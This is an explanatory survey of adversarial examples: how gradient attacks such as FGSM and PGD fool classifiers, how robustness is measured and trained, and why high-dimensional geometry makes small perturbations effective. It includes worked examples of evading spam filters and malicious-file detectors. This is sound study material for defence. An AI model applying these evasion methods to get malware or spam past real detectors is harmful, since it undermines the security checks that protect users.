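# Adversarial examples: why small perturbations fool neural networks, and what this means for tabular and traffic classifiers

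## Adversarial examples and how they are found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, although its true class has not changed. In the best-known case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it an ostrich. Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness, as do models far simpler than neural networks. Researchers can now produce adversarial examples easily, but they still disagree about why such examples exist.

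### Classifiers, budgets and norms

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, x, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Each number in x is a feature. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so x is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. For a PDF file, the features may be keyword counts, and for a network connection, they may be its duration and number of packets. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers speak of the distance between two inputs and of the boundary where the predicted class changes.

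A neural network has many adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. Training sets them to make a quantity called the loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct class y for an input x. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal definition. Start from an input x that the model correctly puts in class c, and fix a measure of distance and a limit ε (epsilon). A point z is an adversarial example for x if it meets three conditions:

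- the model's highest-scoring class for z is not c;
- the distance from x to z is at most ε;
- z is a valid input, for instance an image whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. It is meaningful only once we specify a norm, which measures the size of a change. Suppose an attacker changes three features by 0.3, 0 and −0.4.

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one feature, here 0.4.
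- The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, here 0.5.
- The l0 norm is the number of features changed, here 2.

A common test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, allows an l-infinity change of 8/255, so each colour value may move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The usual l-infinity limit for MNIST is much larger, 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, because its digits are nearly black and white and stay readable after larger changes.

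None of the formal conditions guarantees that the true class stays the same, so the budget must be chosen to ensure this. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier evaluation that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label, so the reported accuracy reflected a weak attack.

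Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A stronger attack may always exist, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes a middle case in which the attacker knows the features and perhaps the type of model, collects similar data, trains a substitute model on it and attacks the substitute. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also fools another. Biggio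 and Roli add that even a black-box attacker knows what task the model performs, roughly what data it learned from, and which kinds of change to the input could affect its features.

### From spam to ostriches

The first adversarial examples against trained classifiers were emails. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game. The filter adds up a weight for each word and blocks the message if the sum passes a threshold. Each change to the message has a cost, so the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the sum under the threshold, and gives up if they cost more than a delivered message is worth.

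Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* soon measured how many words an attacker had to add to get spam past a filter. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages and padded blocked spam with words typical of legitimate mail. An attacker with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. One who could send test messages first needed only 30. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers already used them so often.

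These filters were linear: each feature raised or lowered the score by a fixed weight. In 2013 two groups, working separately and for different reasons, extended the idea to nonlinear models. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017), who worked in computer security, tested attacks on a detector of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They used a gradient (explained below) to choose the changes. The detector relied on keyword counts, and they only allowed the attack to increase these counts, because adding content to a PDF is easy but removing it tends to break the file. Adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear detector. Attacks built on a substitute model trained on only 100 files did almost as well.

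The other group was trying to understand what neural networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, the team looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign an image to another class, and expected the background or the object's shape to change. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with an image x and a wrong label l, and sought the change r with the smallest l2 norm such that the network gives x + r the label l and all pixels stay in their valid range. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, using a general-purpose optimisation method called L-BFGS, and adjusted the weight until the network gave the label l.

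"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. The search worked on every image tried, and the changes were hard to see. The paper tested it on small MNIST networks, on AlexNet (then a leading classifier of photographs) and on a network of about a billion parameters that had learned from YouTube images. For AlexNet, it shows randomly picked pictures that the network labelled "ostrich" after the changes. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the paper's per-pixel measure. On MNIST, a network with a test error of 1.64% fell to 0% accuracy under an average distortion of 0.058.

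Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice that distortion, caused the same network no errors. In another test, noise ten times stronger left the digits hardly readable, but the network still got 51% of them right. The direction of the change therefore mattered much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare yet close to almost every image, like rational numbers among the reals, but did not claim to understand why.

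### Following the gradient

L-BFGS was slow. Nearly all later attacks rest on a simpler observation: the calculation that trains a network can also attack it.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, based on how the loss changes with each parameter. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and computes how the loss changes with each input feature. These d slopes, one per feature, form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇L. A positive slope means that a small increase in the feature raises the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, finds all d slopes in one backward pass.

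Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each slope by +1 or −1, or by 0 if the slope is zero. Each feature with a nonzero slope then moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is linear in the input, no other change within an l-infinity budget raises it more, because the budget limits each feature separately and moving one feature doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The method also provided early evidence for the linear argument, that many tiny changes add up to a large one.

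A small case can be worked by hand. Take a linear classifier that reads three features of a file, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and flags the file as malicious when this score is above zero:

score = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.2

A malicious file has the features (0.5, 0.3, 0.4). Its score is 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the classifier flags it. The logistic function converts this score into a 0.57 probability that the file is malicious. The attacker has an l-infinity budget of 0.1, which means they can change each feature by at most 0.1.

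1. For this model the gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.57) times the weights (2, −3, 1), or about (−0.85, 1.28, −0.43).
2. Its signs are (−1, +1, −1).
3. Multiplying by 0.1 and adding the result to the file gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.3).
4. The new score is 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.3. The probability of "malicious" drops to 0.43 and the file passes.

The score fell by 0.6, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1). Moving each of the three features up or down by 0.1 gives eight possible perturbations, and only two of them push this file's score below zero.

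The best perturbation depends on the norm. With an l2 budget of 0.1, the attacker should follow the gradient itself rather than its signs, which lowers the score by about 0.37, to −0.07. An attacker who can change only one feature should choose x₂, which has the largest weight, and raise it above 0.4.

For a linear model like this one, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst change within the perturbation budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used it against a full-scale linear (logistic) model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% at ε = 0.25.

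### Many small steps

The loss of a neural network is curved, so slopes measured at x may be wrong by the time the input has moved a distance ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and measures again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the point back inside the budget if a step has taken it outside. For an l-infinity budget, the projection is clipping. It moves any feature that has changed by more than ε back to that limit, and any feature outside its valid range back to the nearest edge of the range. For an l2 budget, it shrinks the whole change to length ε if the change is longer than that.

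With steps of 0.06, the file from the example first moves to (0.44, 0.36, 0.34) and then to (0.38, 0.42, 0.28). Every feature has now moved by 0.12, so the projection cuts each move back to 0.1 and returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.3), the same point as before. The extra steps gain nothing on a linear model, but they can help the attack a lot on a nonlinear one. Attackers usually also start from several random points inside the budget and keep the result that is worst for the model.

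Biggio and colleagues used the same loop of step and projection in 2013, but Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The runs ended at many different places with very similar losses, which they took as a sign that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD is still the usual test. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) measured robust accuracy with 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, from three random starts, and counted the worst outcome for each image.

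Measured robustness depends heavily on the effort behind the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to resist attacks, in several ways at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 87.3% |
| fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network was the same each time.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

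A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable at that input, since anyone can check the example. If an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist, because a search can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's safety.

In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments, neural networks looked much harder to evade than the other detectors because their score was almost flat far from the boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files, the search moved again and evasion rose. Biggio and Roli recount a similar case, in which only 0.025% of malicious files had evaded a nonlinear PDF detector. Its developers credited its nonlinearity, but the attack had in effect been one for linear models. Gradient attacks later evaded detectors of this kind.

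Defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a neural network on the output probabilities of another, also proved weak. Existing attacks failed against it, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote new ones for the l0, l2 and l-infinity norms and found that it gave little protection.

Croce and Hein explain one way PGD can fail. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein took a published defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel and divided its scores by a constant before attacking. This restored the gradient, and measured robust accuracy dropped sharply.

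Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them and nobody can tune them badly:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, halving it and returning to the best point so far when progress stalls;
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, aimed in turn at the nine likeliest wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary;
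- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and needs no gradient.

An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it. The variety of attacks matters. One defended CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy under the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy, but 0% under the version with the other loss. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models with fixed parameters and no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

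AutoAttack too gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test for new defences. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the model's answer, and most models have no such proof. One MNIST network in their tests has a proof for 93.32% of test images, and AutoAttack failed on 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

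### Training as a min-max problem

If an attack is a search for the change that raises the loss most, the natural defence is to train on what the search finds. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a single problem. Let S be the set of changes δ that the budget allows, and let E stand for the average over inputs x with their correct labels y:

min over θ of E( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

In this formula, the attacker looks for the allowed change that causes the largest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for the parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average (the outer minimum). If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack within the budget can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee does not cover changes outside S.

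Adversarial training approximately minimizes the worst-case loss. At each training step, the program runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on a batch of inputs against the current network, then updates the parameters using the perturbed inputs. It must generate new examples at each step because the network keeps changing. Goodfellow and colleagues had used an earlier form, with half the loss from clean inputs and half from inputs perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. To justify updating on PGD inputs, Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smoother function than most networks compute, and it requires an exact inner maximum, while PGD finds only an approximate one. In their experiments, the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily.

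For a linear model, the inner maximum can be computed directly, without a search. In the three-feature example, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can always lower a malicious file's score by 0.6, so adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with 0.6 subtracted from that score in advance. The trainer can respond by giving malicious files higher scores or by shrinking the weights, which reduces the amount the attacker can subtract.

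## The view that many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first detailed explanation of adversarial examples. They argued that neural networks are too linear. A linear score with thousands of inputs can change a lot when each input changes a little. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that networks are too nonlinear, which would leave tiny pockets of wrong answers among the right ones.

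### The arithmetic

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so it discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A sensible classifier should ignore changes that small. But, as in the malicious-file example, an attacker who matches every change to the sign of its weight shifts a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n features and a mean absolute weight of m, that is

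ε × m × n

The budget ε stays the same however many features there are, while the shift keeps growing.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the shift is about 0.96, and each feature contributes about 0.0003 on average. If the logistic function converts the score to a probability, a shift of 0.96 can reverse any decision the classifier made with a probability below about 72%.

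Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each feature moves up or down by 8/255. About half of the moves raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel, and the typical net shift grows with the square root of the number of features, n. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical shift is (8/255) × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the aligned shift.

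For the same reason, training with random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of digits with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by 0.25. The network still misclassified 86.2% of test images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### Are deep networks linear enough?

Most modern networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions within which every class score is a weighted sum of the features. Engineers prefer ReLUs because they are easy to train. Even with older, S-shaped units, they tune the network so that the units stay mostly on the nearly straight middle part of their curve. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded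 that a perturbation computed from a single gradient, as if the network were linear, should usually fool it.

They tested this on four kinds of model, including a softmax classifier, which is linear and computes one weighted sum per class. They also tested a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is strongly nonlinear and responds only to inputs close to a stored template.

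| Model | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network also made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues could not get the same benefit in accurate deep models, because the versions nonlinear enough to resist perturbation fitted even their training data badly.

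Two further observations count against the idea of tiny pockets. As a digit was moved steadily further along the attack direction, the maxout network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and its wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range of ε. Different models also tended to make the same mistake. Among examples that fooled both the maxout network and the softmax classifier, both models chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. This pattern would be expected if maxout networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, though that resemblance leaves many shared errors unexplained.

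### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the shift matters only relative to the score it has to overturn, which is also a sum of n terms. If new features resemble the old ones, the score also grows in proportion to n, and the attacker gains nothing.

They checked this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels, n, by 51. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an l2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both norms correspond to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

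They also built a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives all pixels in the right half about the same weight. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also call that image borderline.

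Their own explanation starts from the data manifold, the thin region of input space that contains real data. A decision boundary has to separate the classes inside this region, but training data do little to constrain it outside. The boundary may therefore tilt until it lies close to the manifold and almost parallel to it.

Suppose a classifier has two features, x₁, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x₂, which always stays within 0.001 of zero in real data. The score x₁ alone separates the classes, and an attacker must move a point by 1 to reach the boundary. The score x₁ + 100x₂ separates them equally well, because the second term stays within 0.1 of zero in real data, but an attacker can reach its boundary from the point (1, 0) with a step of only 0.01, almost all of it along x₂.

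Tanay and Griffin showed that a linear classifier's boundary can tilt this way with almost no loss of accuracy whenever the data have a direction of low variance. In one of their calculations, the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. How far a boundary tilts in practice depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. Their classifier's weights pointed along the line between the two class averages when the penalty was strong, but when it was weak, the classifier overfitted the training data and its boundary tilted.

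### When dimension does matter

The black-and-white images are a counterexample to the strongest form of the linear argument, which held that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. But the score grows as fast as the attacker's shift only when most of its terms have the same sign, as they do in those images. If the terms largely cancel, the score grows only with √n, while the shift still grows in proportion to n because the attacker can give all of its terms the same sign.

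Suppose the 3,072 weights of size 0.01 have random signs and the features have a typical size of 0.5. The score then has a typical size of about 0.28, and changing each feature by at most 8/255 can move it by 0.96, about 3.5 times as much. With four times as many features, the ratio doubles to about 7.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked this out for deep networks. Their "first-order" analysis treats the loss as a straight line near each input, so an l-infinity attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. They also corrected the original growth rate from n to √n. Engineers usually start training with random weights of typical size 1/√n, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. With four times as many features, the weights are half as large, so the shift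 ε × m × n only doubles, while the score stays about the same size. The paper proves this growth for a wide range of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, at the start of training.

Training changes the weights, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the slopes still grew with √n and the networks became easier to fool. Adversarial training weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then clean accuracy had begun to fall.

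This seems to conflict with Tanay and Griffin's result on enlarged digits, where image size made no difference. Regularisation may explain the conflict. Tanay and Griffin noted that their linear classifier was regularised strongly enough to lose some accuracy, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that strong regularisation removes the effect of image size. If so, having many features can make a classifier easier to fool, but how much easier depends on how it is trained.

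### Changing only a few features

Linearity can also help an attacker who can change only a few features, but by a large amount. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that in a ReLU network with k classes, changing about k features should be enough to produce any class the attacker wants.

1. Pick any k features and freeze the rest. Within one linear region, the k class scores now depend linearly on k adjustable numbers.
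2. Such a system almost always has a solution, so the attacker can steer all k scores in any chosen direction.
3. On reaching the edge of a region, the attacker recalculates and continues with the same k features. The l0 norm of the change doesn't grow with the number of steps.

The search can get stuck at the edge of a region, but letting it change one more feature usually fixes this. On MNIST, which has ten classes, the method failed when it changed 10 pixels. When it changed 11 of the 784 pixels, it could make the network classify a 7 as any other digit.

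The argument puts no limit on the size of each change, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels have a fixed range. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gives a simple linear example in which the features lie between −1 and 1, none of the n weights exceeds 1/√n, and the score is at least 1. With 784 features, the largest possible weight is 1/28, so an attacker restricted to 11 features would have to move them by more than 2.5 on average to bring the score to 0, which is impossible because the range is only 2 wide.

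### Theorems on random networks

Daniely and Schacham used the l2 norm instead and studied networks with random weights. They proved that if each layer is much narrower than the one before, most such networks change their answer within a distance of about ‖x‖/√n of most inputs x, where ‖x‖ is the input's l2 length and constant and logarithmic factors are left out. Following the gradient in very small steps finds a perturbation that changes the answer.

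For a photograph with 3,072 features of typical size 0.5, ‖x‖/√n is 0.5, so the length of the entire perturbation equals one typical colour value. Spread evenly, the perturbation changes each feature by about 0.009, or just over two steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

In these theorems, the vulnerability comes from the network. They hold even where some other classifier would resist attack, whereas the results on limits that apply to every classifier depend on how the data are distributed.

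Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended the result to wide networks with two layers and showed that one step is enough. They scaled inputs to length √n and proved three facts, each with high probability:

- the score is of roughly constant size, whatever n is;
- the gradient also has roughly constant length;
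- the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √n.

A step of constant length therefore changes the sign of the score, and the network stays close to linear along that step. Bubeck and colleagues described this as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. Montanari and Wu later removed the limits on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022).

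Image classifiers are usually convolutional: they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that nearby adversarial examples exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of any width and any fixed depth, but gave no method for finding them. In February 2026 Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supplied one. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

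- the weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution, as is standard at the start of training;
- the number of layers is fixed, and layers do not widen too much from one to the next;
- the units are smooth, which excludes ReLUs but allows smoothed versions of them;
- no input value exceeds 1 in size.

A single gradient step of constant length then flips the network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. If most input values are not close to zero, the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√n. No general bound could be much smaller, because even a random linear classifier typically requires a change of that order.

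The theorem does not cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer independent random draws.

### From random to trained networks

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, extended the argument to some trained networks. A very wide network can train successfully while each unit's weights barely move from their random starting values, which theorists call lazy training. Wang and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks in this regime remain vulnerable to a single gradient step of order ‖x‖/√n, whatever the training method, including adversarial training.

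They also adversarially trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, keeping the weights within a set distance of their starting values. When this distance was small, robust accuracy fell to zero. When it was slightly larger, the networks resisted every PGD attack at the same budget. So the theorem cannot explain why networks are still vulnerable when their weights move far from their starting values.

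*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) partly answers this by connecting random weights with boundary tilting. Suppose the data lie in a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. Training changes the first layer's weights only along directions in that subspace, so the weights keep their random starting values in every other direction. The trained network has large gradients in those other directions, and an attacker can exploit them by moving an input off the subspace. Starting with smaller weights or penalising large ones reduces this weakness.

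Adversarial training may work in a similar way. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that this training removes the boundary's tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary, which would explain why perturbations against adversarially trained networks stay closer to the data manifold.

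## The view that no classifier can escape in high dimensions

Another group of theorems, most from 2018, applies to every possible classifier, not only to random networks. The argument is that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every input lies close to the edge of its class or to some input that the classifier gets wrong. If this holds for real data, no defence can fully succeed.

### Why almost everything is near an edge

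The argument rests on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that holds a fair share of the probability. Proofs often use an isoperimetric inequality. The classical one is that the ball has the smallest surface of all shapes with the same volume, so adding a thin layer of fixed thickness enlarges a ball less than any other shape. For data from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the region that grows least is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary.

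Suppose inputs have 3,072 features, the same number as CIFAR-10 photographs, and each feature is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that a classifier gets 1% of these inputs wrong.

1. To keep its errors as far as possible from other inputs, the classifier should put them all in a half-space. One choice is the set of inputs whose first feature exceeds 2.33, because 1% of draws do.
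2. Half of all inputs have a positive first feature. Adding at most 2.33 to it turns any of them into an error.
3. A change of 4.66 is enough for 99% of inputs.

Any other arrangement of the errors puts at least as many inputs within the same distance of an error. A typical input has length √3,072, or about 55, so a change of 2.33 is only about 4% of it. With three features, the typical length would be 1.7, and the same change would be larger than the input. Reducing the error rate helps little, since even at one error in a million inputs, half of all inputs still lie within 4.75 of an error.

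### Classifiers that make a few mistakes

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task with two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point lies on. They proved that if it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

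Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability μ. For 1% errors in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Networks of three different designs came close to this limit.

One ReLU network, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues then ran PGD on it, moving points only along their sphere so that the true class could not change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

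The theorem does not limit classifiers that make no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose units square their inputs. With unlimited data, it became perfect and had no adversarial examples, but with a million training points it did have them. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect robust classifier that needs only a modest amount of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Linking every pair closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore connects the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. The geometry of the spheres makes even small error rates dangerous, but it does not force a classifier to make errors.

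*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the result to any concentrated space. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs in such a space, at least half of all inputs lie close to an error, and nearly all inputs lie close to that half. The result applies to inputs with n independent features, whatever the distribution of each. Changing on the order of √n features is then enough to reach an error from most inputs. Independence is a strong assumption for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

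### Classifiers that make no mistakes

Other theorems apply even to perfect classifiers. Any classifier with two or more classes has a decision boundary, and in high dimensions most inputs can lie near it because of concentration of measure.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved this for inputs whose n features lie between 0 and 1, so that they fill a cube. They made three assumptions:

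- the classifier gives every point in the cube a label;
- the region it assigns to the class in question fills at most half of the cube;
- the probability density of that class is nowhere more than U times the density of a uniform spread over the cube.

A random input from the class is then either misclassified or within l2 distance ε of an adversarial example, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

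*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected a misprint in the original exponent to give this form. If the class is spread uniformly, U is 1, and a distance of 1 is enough to cause misclassification for 99.3% of inputs. Shared equally among 3,072 features, that distance changes each one by less than five steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

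The result is much weaker for the l-infinity norm. For example, a classifier might only check whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5. An attacker whose perturbation is limited in l2 norm can put all of it into that pixel. If each pixel can change by at most 8/255, as under an l-infinity limit, the attacker can change the classification only when that pixel is already within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of uniformly random images.

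Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the cube with a generator, a function that turns d random normal numbers into an image. They assumed the generator is smooth, so that changing the numbers by some distance changes the image by at most L times that distance. If no class covers more than half of the images, a change of size 2L is enough to alter any classifier's answer on more than 80% of them. After rescaling, a typical image has length about √d, so this change is relatively small when d is large and L is not. They also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many adversarial perturbations, which is one possible reason adversarial examples transfer between classifiers.

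They then compared the theory with real networks, using a generator trained on CIFAR-10 with d = 100. In theory, a change of 10% of an image's length should be enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. In practice, a change of about 0.02% was enough for an ordinary network, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The networks were 50 to 500 times more fragile than the theorem requires, so unless the bound is very loose, most of their weakness must have another source.

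### Are real images spread out enough?

The cube theorem depends heavily on U. If each of a class's 3,072 features stays within half of its possible range, the class fills at most 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which means changing a typical feature by almost half of its full range. Such a class may still be easy to attack, but the theorem does not prove that it is.

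Shafahi and colleagues examined this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies. They proved that the l2 change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b, as does the l2 length of the image. Adding dimensions this way therefore does not make classifiers unavoidably easier to fool. Ordinarily trained networks still became easier to fool on the larger digits, which the researchers attributed to weak training.

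Gilmer and colleagues had also found a gap on MNIST between how far errors could be from the digits and how far they were. They constructed a region that holds 1% of the digits but lies at an average l2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this check into a general method. They searched for a region that holds a set share of the images, as a classifier's errors would, and has as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. Their search covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They compared the best regions with the networks of Mądry and colleagues, at similar clean error rates:

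| Data and l-infinity budget | Images in or near the best error region | Images on which attacks fooled the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.2% | 53.0% |

The network was already close to the estimated limit on MNIST, but concentration could not explain the gap on CIFAR-10. A better search can only lower the estimates in the middle column, and Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) soon found one in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For a clean error rate of about 5% on CIFAR-10, the earlier method had estimated that 18.1% of images were in or near the error region, while theirs estimated 6.3%. They concluded that concentration "is not an important factor" in the weakness of existing classifiers on these image sets.

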